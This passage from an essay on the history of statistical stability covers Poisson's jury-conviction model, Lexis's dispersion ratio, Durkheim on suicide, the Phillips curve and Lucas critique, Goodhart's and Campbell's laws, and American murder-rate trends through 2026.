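| 1825 to 1830 | Seven votes | None | 60.9% |
| 1831 | Eight votes | 53.8% | 53.9% |
| 1832 to 1834 | Eight votes, with extenuating circumstances | None | 59.2% |

The average for the three years was 5.4 percentage points above the rate for 1831. In 1832 alone, there were nearly 400 more convictions than there would have been at the 1831 rate. The transfer of cases to lower courts cannot have caused the rise, because most of it came before 1833. Political trials are a more serious problem, because Poisson left them out of the figures for 1832 and 1833. With them included, the conviction rate for those years was about 57%. If the count for 1831 includes political trials, a like-for-like comparison would show a rise closer to 3 points than to 5.

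In September 1835 the law changed again. Seven votes were once more enough to convict, jurors could still find extenuating circumstances, and they now voted in secret. Poisson calculated that, if nothing else had changed, the conviction rate would be 0.6635, which is the previous rate of 0.5924 plus 0.0711 for convictions by seven votes to five. But he had measured the 0.0711 before jurors could soften a sentence, and that option might have altered how often they split seven to five. Secret voting might also change their decisions. He left the true rate to be determined from later official reports.

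His caution was justified. The law of 1831 only changed the number of votes needed to convict, so a tally of earlier votes could show its effect. The laws of 1832 and 1835 gave jurors new reasons to vote differently, and earlier votes could not show how jurors would respond to them.

Quetelet noticed that courts in the Low Countries convicted about 85% of the accused, compared with 61% in France, although both used the same French code. In the Low Countries, panels of judges decided cases without a jury. Quetelet declined to say whether the conviction rate was higher there because judges were harsher than jurors or because prosecutors were more careful about whom they accused.

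Belgium restored juries in mid-1831. Poisson reports that the acquittal rate, previously about 18%, was 41%, 40% and 39% in the next three years, almost exactly the French level. This strongly suggests that juries accounted for the earlier difference between the two countries. However, the revolution that separated Belgium from the Netherlands shortly before could also have affected the rate, because a new state may choose its prosecutions differently.

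### Poisson's model of a juror

Poisson also wanted to know how often juries were right. In his model, each juror independently reaches the correct decision with probability u, and before the trial there is a probability k that the accused ought to be convicted. (By this he meant that the case was strong enough for public safety to require a conviction. He did not claim to measure actual guilt.) The probability that exactly seven of the twelve jurors vote to convict is then

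792·[k·u⁷·(1−u)⁵ + (1−k)·u⁵·(1−u)⁷]

The number 792 counts the ways of choosing seven jurors from twelve. The part with k covers defendants who ought to be convicted, so the seven jurors who vote to convict are right and the other five are wrong. The part with 1−k covers defendants who ought to be acquitted, so the seven are wrong and the five are right. Adding the corresponding terms for seven to twelve votes to convict gives the total conviction rate.

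The court reports supplied both quantities, so Poisson had two equations for two unknowns. He found that u was slightly below 0.75 and k about 0.64. These values reproduce the reported conviction rate of 61% and seven-to-five share of 7%. From separate estimates for the two kinds of crime, he concluded that juries voting by at least eight to four wrongly convicted about seven people a year, and that about 360 people a year wrongly went free.

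### Poinsot's objection

When Poisson presented this work to the Academy of Sciences in 1836, the mathematician Louis Poinsot objected. Poisson's *Note sur le calcul des probabilités* records the discussion, including Poinsot's fullest statement. Poinsot accepted the use of probability in lotteries, annuities and insurance, where one can list the possible cases and suppose them equally likely. He rejected using it to represent a witness's truthfulness by a number, as if people were dice with some faces for truth and others for error. He considered it "a kind of aberration of the mind" to advise anybody on a criminal case from such a calculation. At an earlier session he had argued that on questions this delicate, two people could reach different answers from the same data.

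A formula by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a 29% chance that a conviction by seven votes to five is wrong, whatever the jurors' abilities. Poisson's estimate was 6%. Laplace had assumed that guilt and innocence were equally likely before the verdict, and that a juror's chance of being right was equally likely to lie anywhere between one half and one. Poisson thought both assumptions unjustified and estimated the probability of guilt before the verdict and the jurors' reliability from the court records.

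In his reply, Poisson said that probability theory confirms good sense when it is sound and corrects it when it is not. For example, two tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are more likely to agree than to differ, though most people would suppose the two outcomes equally likely. If the bias is 55 to 45, the probability that the tosses agree is 50.5%. Poisson said that general misgivings did not count as a refutation, and that a critic had to show where the calculation or the reasoning went wrong, or where it disagreed with observation.

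The model disagrees with observation at one important point, as Poisson's own figures show. He calculated that, with the French values of u and k, all twelve jurors would vote to convict in only about one trial in 50. Yet English juries, which had to be unanimous, were convicting about 71% of the accused. He supposed that some English jurors gave up their own opinion to reach agreement. If so, their votes were not independent, and the votes of French jurors who deliberated together probably weren't either. Sheynin, who translated the book, notes that Poisson never mentions this dependence. He also cites the mathematician Henri Poincaré's later complaint that people behave like Panurge's sheep, which in Rabelais's story follow one another into the sea.

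The model did better on another check. It predicted that judges, if they were as reliable as jurors, would side with the jury's minority in about 282 of the 1,911 cases decided seven to five. They did so in 314. The difference is about twice the spread expected from chance, and Poisson thought it too small to settle whether judges and jurors were equally reliable.

Nobody could check the estimates of wrongful verdicts. Poisson argued that they deserved the same confidence as results that experience had confirmed, because they followed from the same principles. He compared them to a prediction of the next return of Halley's comet, around 1910, which nobody in his audience could hope to verify. The comet prediction had better support, however, because astronomers had already seen the comet return as predicted, while nobody had ever compared an estimated number of wrongful convictions with the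 true number.

Poinsot's objection is therefore strong against the estimates of how often jurors were right, but it has little force against the subtraction for 1831, which uses only a count of votes and assigns no number to anyone's judgement.

The mathematician Charles Dupin disputed that the conviction rate was stable, pointing out that the revolutionary tribunal of the 1790s had acquitted about 5% of the accused, and that acquittals became rarer as it held more trials. Poisson answered that his equations had a second solution for such times. Replacing u by 1−u and k by 1−k leaves every predicted rate the same, so the figures fit a court that is usually wrong as well as they fit one that is usually right. He chose the first solution for ordinary courts because he thought it unreasonable to suppose that they were generally unjust. This answer preserves the equations, but it concedes that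 conviction rates alone cannot show whether juries are reliable.

Dupin also objected that juries in the north and south of France convicted at different rates, so Poisson's national average described neither. Poisson agreed that the rate varied by region, sex and type of crime, and he hoped that more data would allow separate estimates. He maintained that until then the national average was still constant and worth knowing. It was also the relevant rate for a legislature choosing one rule for every jury in France.

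## The free-will dispute and the first tests of stability, 1857 to 1921

Quetelet called the yearly number of crimes frighteningly regular, but he did not compare its variation with what chance alone would produce. In the decades after him, writers argued about whether such regularity left room for free will, and only slowly began to ask how regular the figures were.

### Buckle's law and Wagner's decree

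The English historian Henry Thomas Buckle published the first volume of his *History of Civilization in England* in 1857. He held that earlier events, in the mind or in the outside world, cause everything people do, and he cited statistics on murder, suicide and marriage as proof. *Buckle's History of Civilization in England*, a review from April 1858 republished in 2016, described the book as nearly the first British attempt to treat history as a science.

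London recorded 266 suicides in 1846, then 256, 247, 213 and 229 in the next four years. Buckle concluded that in a given state of society "a certain number of persons must put an end to their own life", and that neither love of life nor fear of the next world could check this law. He thought that food prices and wages governed the number of marriages in England, and that personal feelings had little effect. He also noted that the number of letters people posted without an address stayed much the same from year to year.

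The German economist Adolph Wagner took up the theme in 1864, in a book on the laws behind seemingly arbitrary human actions. *New German publications*, a letter to the Assurance Magazine, reports that Wagner had no doubt that such laws existed and supported his view with figures on marriages, suicides and crimes. He imagined a state that decrees in advance how many of its people will kill themselves each year. The recorded numbers were much as if a state had issued such a decree.

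### Whether a steady total binds anyone

The philosopher and mathematician Moritz Wilhelm Drobisch replied in 1867 that the regularity results from many separate acts, which people perform for their own reasons under fairly constant conditions. He argued that it does not determine those acts.

Drobisch was right about this. A clerk gets a yearly total by adding up acts that people have already performed, so the total cannot command those acts or give people a reason to perform them, the way a decree can.

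The two pictures also have different observable consequences. Suppose that London expects 242 suicides in a year and has already had 242 by the end of November. Under a decree, December would have none. If people act independently, the risk in December is the same as usual and the year ends above average. A binding total would therefore vary less from year to year than independent acts do, because later months would have to offset any early excess.

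Steady totals are not evidence that causes determine each separate act, a claim Buckle could maintain even if he gave up the quota. The claim may be true, but a population of machines and a population of free people with a stable mixture of reasons could produce the same totals. The link between marriages and food prices doesn't settle the matter either, since a couple who postpone their wedding because bread is expensive have a reason for doing so. The steady totals do count against the view that free choices are erratic when added together.

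According to Sheynin (2008) in *Bortkiewicz' Alleged Discovery*, German statisticians rejected Quetelet's approach and his supposed denial of free will after he died in 1874, because they did not understand that a statistical rate does not apply to any given individual.

*The German controversy on the methods of moral statistics* (Lücke, 2020) compares Wagner with two other economists, Georg Friedrich Knapp and Gustav Schmoller. Their school regarded a person as part of a social and ethical community, and based its demands for social reform on its research. On this view, shared customs and institutions can keep a total steady without forcing anyone. The theologian Alexander von Oettingen also accepted the regularities, and in *Die Moralstatistik und die christliche Sittenlehre* (1868) he used them as the empirical basis for a Christian social ethics.

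The English logician John Venn doubted that the regularities were as fundamental as Quetelet supposed. According to Armatte's *Statut de la Dispersion* (2010), Venn complained in 1888 that Quetelet had treated games of chance, physical measurements and social behaviour as if they varied in the same way. Venn thought that no population was truly homogeneous, because many disturbing causes act on the members of a nation. He also thought that nobody who accepted evolution could believe in a fixed human type. He and some other writers attributed part of the regularity to classification, because anyone who counts only cases of the same kind should expect fairly regular counts.

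William Guy re-examined Quetelet's data in 1885, at the jubilee of the Royal Statistical Society in London. Armatte describes Guy's test as rather crude, but Guy concluded from it that the fluctuations far outweighed the stability. He also found that the steadiest social figures were not those that depended on the physical world, and he thought that free will and habit together kept behaviour regular.

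### Lexis's dispersion ratio

Wilhelm Lexis made the comparison with chance systematic. He had trained as a mathematician and came to know Quetelet's work while studying social science in Paris. His main paper on the subject is *Ueber die Theorie der Stabilität statistischer Reihen* (1879). The French actuary Émile Dormoy had devised a comparable test in 1874, and Heiss, in *Lexis, Wilhelm*, lists an 1859 paper by Robert Campbell on uniformity in statistical tables among the possible forerunners.

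Lexis's measure, the dispersion ratio, is

Q = observed spread ÷ chance spread

For a yearly rate such as the share of defendants convicted, the chance spread is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the average rate and n is the number of cases in a year. The observed spread is the standard deviation of the yearly rates, calculated with the number of years minus one as the divisor. The calculation does not depend on what the cases are about. Hertz, in *Lexis, Wilhelm*, reports that the letter Q honours Quetelet.

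Lexis distinguished three cases, which can be illustrated with urns of white and black balls. Suppose somebody draws 100 balls each year, putting each one back before drawing the next, and counts the white ones.

**Normal dispersion** occurs when every draw comes from the same urn. If half its balls are white, the count has a variance of 25, and Q differs from 1 only by chance.

**Smaller dispersion than chance** occurs when draws alternate between an urn with 20 white and 30 black balls and another with 30 white and 20 black. Every year has the same mixture of draws, so the variance falls to 24 and Q to about 0.98. Q can be much lower if results adjust to one another, as under a quota.

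**Greater dispersion than chance** occurs when all of a year's draws come from one of these two urns, picked at random for that year. The variance rises to 124 and Q to about 2.2. This is the common shock of the earlier variance formula, since one change affects every draw in the year. (Writers on Lexis use "supernormal" for opposite cases, depending on whether they mean the spread or the stability.)

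### The series that passed

Lexis began with the monthly ratio of boys to girls among births in 34 Prussian districts over two years, which gave him 816 figures. With few exceptions, they varied about as much as draws from an urn with 1,063 white balls for every 1,000 black ones. Yearly figures for English counties and French departments gave similar results. Sheynin (2019), in *Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz. The theory of population and moral statistics*, translates a detailed account of this work that Lexis's student Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz published in 1904.

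The ratio of boys to girls among children who died before about age five also came close to normal dispersion. At other ages the ratio of male to female deaths often varied several times as much as expected by chance. Lexis supposed that men and women led such different lives that the dangers to one sex could change without affecting the other.

Most other ratios in population and moral statistics showed greater dispersion. Dormoy's test was equally severe, and only the sex ratio at birth passed it. Dormoy nevertheless concluded that people in large numbers are subject to "laws of fatality". Bortkiewicz strongly disagreed, though Sheynin sees nothing in Lexis's theory that contradicts Dormoy. Sheynin has a point, because Q measures how much a rate varies, which does not show whether causes determine each act.

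Q does bear on Wagner's decree. Lexis reasoned that a value clearly below 1 would indicate that some authority or internal connection regulated the total. He found no such value in any series on population or morals that lacked an obvious regulator, and even the steadiest of them were only as steady as a game of chance. This is good evidence against a fixed quota. It does not exclude a quota that somebody changes every year, but such a quota would not explain the steadiness.

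Lexis explained why rates change slowly without appealing to a ruling law. Each group in a population has its own probability of marrying or offending, and the proportions of the groups shift only gradually. People age one year at a time, and occupations and fortunes usually last for years, so only a catastrophe can change the mixture quickly. Individuals are replaced by others who are statistically interchangeable with them. Lexis's "abstract man" therefore differs from Quetelet's average man in having no definite traits, only a probability of acting one way or the other.

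### Two French series

Neither Quetelet nor Poisson calculated Q for the French court records. The figures that follow are a modern calculation from their published counts.

Quetelet's four totals of accused people, for 1826 to 1829, average 7,171.5, and the squared differences from this average sum to 183,481. Dividing that sum by three gives a variance of about 61,160. Since an accusation was a rare event, chance alone would produce a variance almost equal to the average count, or about 7,170. The observed variance is 8.5 times as large, and Q, the square root of this ratio, is about 2.9.

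Chance alone is unlikely to produce a squared ratio as high as 8.5, even over only four years. Heiss reports that the Russian statistician Aleksandr Chuprov showed in 1922 that when only chance is at work, the squared ratio averages 1, with a variance of about 2/(n − 1) for n years. For four years that gives a standard deviation of about 0.8, so 8.5 is about nine standard deviations above the average.

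Yet the observed spread was only 247 people, or 3.4% of the average, so Quetelet could forecast the number of accused within a few percent even though the probability of accusation was changing. Subtracting the chance variance leaves a yearly variation of about 3.2% in that probability.

The conviction rates can be treated in the same way. Poisson's counts for 1825 to 1830 give an observed spread of 0.98 percentage points around a rate of about 61%. Chance alone would give 0.58 points, so Q is about 1.7. (It is about 1.6 with the misprinted number of convictions for 1830.) His other tables allow more comparisons:

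| Series | Years | Observed spread | Chance spread | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People accused, France | 1826 to 1829 | 247 (3.4%) | 85 (1.2%) | 2.9 |
| People accused, England | 1832 to 1836 | 876 (4.2%) | 145 (0.7%) | 6.0 |
| Share convicted, France | 1825 to 1829 | 0.64 points | 0.58 points | 1.1 |
| Share convicted, France | 1825 to 1830 | 0.98 points | 0.58 points | 1.7 |
| Share convicted, France | 1832 to 1834 | 0.57 points | 0.58 points | 1.0 |
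| Share convicted, France | 1825 to 1834 | 2.3 points | 0.58 points | 4.0 |
| Share convicted, England | 1832 to 1836 | 0.62 points | 0.31 points | 2.0 |
| Civil judgments upheld on appeal, France | 1832 to 1834 | 0.98 points | 0.52 points | 1.9 |

The conviction rate in French jury trials varied about as much as draws from a single urn would between 1825 and 1829, and again between 1832 and 1834, although three years is a very short test. The revolution of 1830 raises Q to 1.7, and the later changes in jury law raise it to 4.0 for the whole decade. The rate therefore depended on causes that stayed nearly constant for a few years and then changed abruptly. A forecaster in 1829 had good reason to expect about 61% again, but could not have predicted the fall to 54% in 1831 from the earlier figures.

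The English conviction rate varied less than the French one of 1825 to 1830, yet its Q is higher. English courts tried about three times as many people, so chance accounts for less of the variation. Q is therefore a poor guide to forecast accuracy, which has to be judged from the observed spread. Q helps to judge whether chance alone explains that spread or whether the causes were also changing.

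Part of the excess in the French figures may have arisen because some people were tried together. There were about seven accused for every five cases, and co-defendants probably often shared a verdict. If they always did, the chance variance would be at least 1.4 times as large, and Q for convictions from 1825 to 1830 would drop from 1.7 to 1.4 or less. With only six years of data, such a value is not clearly different from 1. After the same correction, Q for the number of accused could still be as high as 2.5.

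The test can also miss a changing probability. The change raises Q, but a limit on the total lowers it, so the two together can produce a value near 1. French courts, for example, may have been able to hold only a limited number of trials. Sheynin judges that Chuprov's later work almost entirely undermined Lexis's claim that each range of Q identifies a particular mechanism. A high Q is still good evidence of a changing probability if the cases are independent.

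### Horse kicks and other rare events

Bortkiewicz noticed that series with small counts usually passed the test. In *Das Gesetz der kleinen Zahlen* (The Law of Small Numbers, 1898) he examined suicides and fatal accidents in groups where they were rare. His best-known example is the number of Prussian soldiers killed by horse kicks. Ten army corps over 20 years give 200 yearly counts, with 122 deaths in all, an average of 0.61 per corps per year.

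When an event is rare and cases are independent, the probability of exactly k events is approximately

e⁻ᵐ·mᵏ / k!

where m is the expected number, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). Poisson had derived this formula, which now bears his name. With m = 0.61 it fits the deaths very closely:

| Deaths in one corps in one year | Times observed | Times expected |
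|---|---|---|
| 0 | 109 | 108.7 |
| 1 | 65 | 66.3 |
| 2 | 22 | 20.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.1 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 0.7 |

Q for these 200 counts is almost exactly 1. It would be wrong to conclude that the danger from horses never changed. For rare events, the earlier variance formula gives

Q² = 1 + m·v²

where v is the wobble in the probability as a fraction of its average. If the risk had varied by 30% between corps and years, v² would be 0.09 and Q would be only about 1.03. Nobody could distinguish that from 1 with 200 counts. The same 30% wobble in the number of accused in France would have produced a Q of about 25.

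Buckle's London suicides illustrate the same problem. From 1846 to 1850 the yearly number had a spread of 8.8% around its average, much more than the 3.4% for the French accused. But Q is only about 1.4, which over five years is compatible with chance alone. It is also compatible with a probability that moved by 6% a year, so Buckle had too few deaths to tell whether his law was constant.

Bortkiewicz at first presented the good fit of small counts as a law in its own right. The Russian mathematician Andrei Markov objected that a large Q was hardly possible with small numbers, and Andrei Kolmogorov wrote in 1954 that the "law" was merely a name for Poisson's formula. Sheynin agrees with Kolmogorov. By 1904 Bortkiewicz was warning statisticians not to restrict themselves to small counts, because these conceal how much the underlying probability has changed, which was usually more important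 to find out.

In 1931 he tested whether such changes affected different places at the same time, using suicide rates in 40 German states and provinces from 1902 to 1911. Armatte reports that the rates tended to move together, with an average correlation of 0.38 (1 would be perfect agreement), so Q was higher for the whole country than for the average province. For marriage rates in six cities, including Barcelona, Boston and Melbourne, the average correlation was −0.05. Evidently the German provinces shared some causes of suicide that changed from year to year, but the cities, which were on three continents, shared no such causes of marriage.

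### Durkheim on suicide rates

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim had already argued in *Suicide* (1897) that a suicide rate is a property of a society as a whole. He found that each society had its own rate, which changed slowly in ordinary times although different people died each year. He rejected Quetelet's average man as an explanation because suicide is so rare that the average person never commits it. In his view, the rate depended on how closely a society bound its members together and how firmly it limited their desires.

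Durkheim's evidence included sudden rises in suicide during crises. In France, bankruptcies normally grew by 3.2% a year between 1845 and 1869, but they jumped by 26% in 1847, 37% in 1854 and 20% in 1861. Suicides, which normally rose by 2% a year, increased by 17%, 8% and 9% in those years. With more than 3,000 suicides a year, chance alone would seldom change the total by more than about 5%, so it does not explain these increases.

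Durkheim pointed out that suicides did not fall when life became easier, as they would if hardship were the cause. In 1850 wheat in Prussia was cheaper than in any other year from 1848 to 1881, yet suicides rose from 1,527 to 1,736. He concluded that any abrupt change, including a sudden gain, could unsettle people by removing the usual limits on what they wanted. But suicides fell by 14% in both Austria and Italy after war broke out between them in 1866, which Durkheim attributed to stronger social ties.

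The Prussian rise of 1850 is nearly four times the spread expected by chance for a difference between two years. His other Prussian example is much weaker. When wheat became cheap again in 1858 and 1859, suicides rose from 2,038 to 2,126 and then to 2,146, and chance could easily account for both increases. Even the 1850 rise shows only that cheap bread did not prevent an increase in suicides, not that the removal of limits caused it.

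Critics have objected more to Durkheim's comparison of religions. He reported that Protestants killed themselves more often than Catholics, and explained this by the closer ties within Catholic communities. Most of his figures came from earlier researchers, including Wagner, who had been more careful about generalising from them. In later research, the difference seemed to be confined to German-speaking Europe. Frans van Poppel and Lincoln Day argued in 1996 that recording practices could account for all of it, because Catholics tended to register deaths as sudden or ill-defined when Protestants would have registered them as suicides. As with Quetelet's hidden crimes, a recording error that stays constant over time has little effect on comparisons between years, but it can create a false difference between groups.

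A second objection is that researchers cannot safely infer individuals' risks from the rates of the groups they belong to. Suppose a province that is 80% Protestant has 200 suicides per million people, and a province that is 20% Protestant has 100. Catholics could still have the higher rate in both provinces. The overall rates would be the same if the first province had 150 suicides per million Protestants and 400 per million Catholics, and the second had 60 and 110. Statisticians call it the ecological fallacy to conclude from the overall rates alone that Protestants are more at risk.

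Durkheim's defenders reply that he wanted to explain why rates differ between social environments, and made no claim about particular people. This answers objections to his general argument that rates vary with the state of a society, but it works less well for his account of religion, because provincial totals alone cannot show whether the suicides were Catholic or Protestant.

### Keynes's criticism of Quetelet

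The economist John Maynard Keynes reviewed this work in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). According to Heiss, he complained that Quetelet and others had asserted the stability of social statistics from year to year with little evidence. Keynes also disliked Poisson's name for the law of large numbers, because it suggested that every kind of event becomes regular if one collects enough cases. He preferred the term "stability of statistical frequencies", which has to be established for each series, and he thought that stable frequencies were not very common.

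The criticism of Quetelet's method is fair, but it is somewhat harsh on his results, since his forecast of the number of accused in 1830 was close. He mistakenly took small changes in that number as a sign that the causes of crime were constant, although the four totals he printed were enough to suggest otherwise.

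## Inflation, crime and death rates since 1950

A rate that has been steady for decades can stop being a good guide to the future. Sometimes people change their behaviour in response to someone using the regularity, as they did when governments tried to trade inflation for jobs. The causes behind the rate can also change for other reasons, as they did for American murders in the 1990s and for deaths in 2020.

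### The Phillips curve

Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage*, compared British unemployment with the yearly change in wages. Wages rose faster when unemployment was low. For the years 1861 to 1913 he fitted the curve

wage growth = −0.9 + 9.638·U^(−1.394)

where U is the unemployment rate and both quantities are percentages. At 5.5% unemployment the formula gives no change in wages, at 2.5% a rise of 1.8% a year, and at 1% a rise of 8.7%. Humphrey (1986), in *The Early History of the Phillips Curve*, notes that the same curve also matched the years 1948 to 1957. That is an impressive result, because two world wars and a depression separated those years from the data Phillips had used.

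In 1960 the economists Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named the curve after Phillips and redrew it for American prices. They guessed that stable prices would require 5 to 6% unemployment, and that 3% unemployment would mean inflation of 4 to 5% a year. They called this a menu of choice, but warned that it applied only to the next few years and that the policy a government chose might shift the curve.

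Many later accounts blame Samuelson and Solow's article for encouraging inflationary policy. Forder (2010), in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, found that economists who wrote about the article in the 1960s did not read it that way. But some economists came to believe in a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In 1976 Lucas complained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the case for sustained inflation was getting more serious attention than it had for decades, and that it rested entirely on simulations with models that included a Phillips curve.

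### What Friedman and Phelps predicted

The American economists Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued in the late 1960s that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would disappear if a government relied on it. Workers care about what their wages will buy, but according to Econlib, an online economics encyclopedia, they at first mistake a rise in money wages for a real gain and supply more labour. Once they expect higher inflation, they demand wages that keep up with it, and unemployment returns to its old level.

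A small model shows the effect:

u = u* − a·(π − πᵉ)

Here u is the unemployment rate, π is inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The unemployment rate is u* when inflation matches what they expected, and a measures how strongly unexpected inflation lowers unemployment. In this example, u* is 5% and a is 0.5.

Suppose inflation has varied randomly around zero for 20 years, so people sensibly expect zero. A statistician who plots those years will find that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. The government concludes that it can have 3% unemployment if it accepts 4% inflation. Each year after that, people adjust the inflation rate they expect by half of the previous year's error. The table compares two policies: holding inflation at 4%, and doing whatever is necessary to keep unemployment at 3%.

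| Year | Expected inflation, if actual inflation stays at 4% | Resulting unemployment | Expected inflation, if unemployment stays at 3% | Inflation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3.0% | 0% | 4% |
| 2 | 2% | 4.0% | 2% | 6% |
| 3 | 3% | 4.5% | 4% | 8% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 6% | 10% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 4.9% | 8% | 12% |

Under the first policy, nearly all the gain in employment is gone by the fifth year, but the inflation remains. Under the second, the gain lasts only because inflation rises by two points every year. The statistician estimated *a* correctly but wrongly assumed that expected inflation would stay at zero.

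Phelps (1967) concluded in *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time* that the only lasting Phillips curve was a vertical line at the unemployment rate u*. He thought earlier studies had found a fairly stable curve because expected inflation had varied little in the years they covered. Friedman guessed, on limited evidence, that the first effects of higher inflation would last two to five years and that full adjustment would take a couple of decades.

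In 1963 American unemployment was 5.7% and consumer prices rose 1.3%. In 1971 unemployment was almost the same, at 5.9%, but prices rose 4.4%. By 1975 unemployment was 8.5% and prices rose 9.1%. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Milton Friedman* (2022) plots inflation against unemployment and shows a neat downward curve for the 1960s that disappears in the data for 1970 to 2015. It credits Friedman and Phelps with being almost alone in predicting this.

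The 1975 figures are weak evidence for their explanation. Oil prices had roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which would have raised both inflation and unemployment even if nobody's expectations had changed. The 1971 figures are better evidence because they predate the oil shock.

### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas turned this into a general objection to how economists evaluated policies. Their models were equations for spending, investment, wages and so on, estimated from past data. To compare two policies, they put different tax rates or spending plans into the equations and calculated the results.

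Lucas pointed out that the equations summarise decisions people made under the old policy. Those decisions depended on what people expected, and a new policy gives them reason to expect something else. The equations will then change, so a model that forecasts the next few months well may be no use for choosing between policies.

In his inflation example, sellers in many separate markets see the price of their own product but not the general price level. If their price goes up, demand for their product may have grown, which makes it worth producing more. Or all prices may have risen, in which case it is not. Sellers therefore treat only a fraction θ of any unexpected rise as a real gain:

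θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. Total output then exceeds its normal level by

θ·β·(p − p̂)

where p is the general price level, p̂ is the level people expected (both as logarithms), and β measures how strongly sellers respond to a real gain. Steady inflation raises p and p̂ equally and has no effect on output.

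The slope of the trade-off also depends on policy. If σ² equals τ², θ is one half. If the government keeps surprising people until σ² is three times τ², θ falls to one quarter, and a surprise of the same size has half the effect it had before.

Lucas's calculation for a tax credit on new machinery shows how much expectations can matter. Firms buy somewhat more machinery if they think the credit is permanent, but they rush to buy if they think it will soon end. With capital costs of 14% a year and depreciation of 15%, he found that switching on a credit that typically lasts one year and then disappears for five would increase the amount of machinery that firms want by about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit of the same size would. He expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller if firms take time to adjust. An average treatment effect estimated from one kind of credit could therefore be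 badly wrong for the other.

Lucas did not think this mattered much for short-term forecasts, because forecasters regularly re-estimated their equations and corrected them for recent errors. This let them follow a changing relation without understanding it. He also thought researchers could predict responses to a policy if it followed a settled rule that the public understood. He wrote that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

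### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The British economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to set targets for the quantity of money because it had moved predictably with other economic quantities. According to *Goodhart's Law* (2018), a blog's copy of what appears to be his own account, these relations then broke down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. This comparison matters because the oil shock and rising inflation might have disturbed all the measures, targeted or not.

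In a paper on the demand for money in Japan, Takeda and Ueda quote Goodhart's claim that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse" when somebody leans on it to control the economy. Goodhart meant the line humorously, and "tend to" leaves room for exceptions. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the more familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

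In the mid-1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated the law that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was President Nixon's campaign against crime, during which police improved the figures by leaving crimes out or recording them as less serious ones. A test can similarly distort teaching when teachers drill pupils for it and neglect the rest of the subject.

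Goodhart's law can hold even if every figure is accurate, because it concerns the relation between two quantities. Campbell's law describes how the figures come to mean something different, as Quetelet feared crime figures would if the ratio of known to unknown crimes changed. Both laws overlap with performative prediction, in which using a prediction changes the outcome.

### How much survives a change of policy

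None of these arguments implies that every regularity fails once a government uses it. Phelps noted that if expected inflation of one point shifted the curve by less than one point, a lasting trade-off would remain, although a steeper one. In the model above, let people build only a fraction c of the inflation they expect into their behaviour. Once expectations have caught up,

u = u* − a·(1 − c)·π

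If c is 0.75, inflation of 4% permanently lowers unemployment from 5% to 4.5%. If c is 1, inflation has no lasting effect on unemployment. Estimates from the 1950s and 1960s often put c well below 1, and those that included the 1970s were closer to 1. Economic theory gave good reasons to expect a value near 1, but data were needed to measure how close it was and how quickly people adjusted.

Other relations have held up better. Statistical tests of models that use only past data often failed to find the instability Lucas had predicted, even though the American central bank changed its behaviour considerably after 1979. One explanation is that the change was too small to alter the models noticeably. Lucas expected β to be fairly stable, because it depends on things like how easily sellers can store goods. When France began to require eight jurors' votes for a conviction in 1831, Poisson could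 estimate the effect quite well from earlier votes.

The critique is therefore right in principle, but its practical importance varies. A relation is most likely to break down when people notice the policy and can gain by changing their behaviour. Death rates are less vulnerable, because someone who learns the death rate for their age can do relatively little to change their own risk.

### Forecasts of American crime in the 1990s

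The causes of crime can change greatly without any such reaction to a policy. The American murder rate rose from 4.1 per 100,000 people in 1955 to 10.2 in 1980. It was still 9.5 in 1993, by which time killings by teenagers had risen steeply.

In the mid-1990s several researchers predicted that youth crime would get worse. The political scientist James Q. Wilson calculated that by the end of the decade there would be a million more Americans aged 14 to 17. Half would be boys, and he expected 6% of those boys, or 30,000, to become frequent offenders. The criminologist James Alan Fox estimated that population growth alone would raise the number of teenage killers to nearly 5,000 a year by 2005. Another political scientist, John DiIulio, popularised the word "super-predators" for the young criminals he expected.

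The number of teenagers grew, but the murder rate fell to 5.5 by 2000, and arrests of juveniles for murder fell by more than two thirds. In the notation used earlier, the forecasters were right about n, the number of teenagers, but badly wrong about p, the probability that each would commit a crime. They could predict n because the future teenagers had already been born, but nothing comparable fixed p.

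The warnings cannot have started the decline in the murder rate, because it was already falling when the researchers issued them. They might still have helped prevent the crime wave, since most states passed harsher laws for young offenders during the 1990s.

Researchers still disagree about why crime in the United States fell in the 1990s. In 2004 the economist Steven Levitt credited larger police forces, more imprisonment, the fading of the crack cocaine epidemic and the legalisation of abortion in the 1970s. Other economists found an error in the work behind the abortion claim, and researchers also dispute how much imprisonment contributed. Canada's murder rate fell by about a third in the same decade without a comparable increase in imprisonment, which suggests that the two countries shared some of the causes.

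### The rise of 2020 and the fall since

These murder rates per 100,000 people come from the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026):

| Year | 2006 | 2010 | 2014 | 2016 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 5.7 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 4.1 |

(The FBI warns that its estimate for 2021 is not comparable with other years, because too few police agencies supplied data.)

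In 2020 the murder rate rose by about 30%. By 2025 it had fallen to the level of 1955 and 1956, the lowest since national estimates began in 1936. The 18.5% fall in 2025 was the largest in one year. According to the FBI's preliminary figures, police recorded 23.0% fewer murders in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025.

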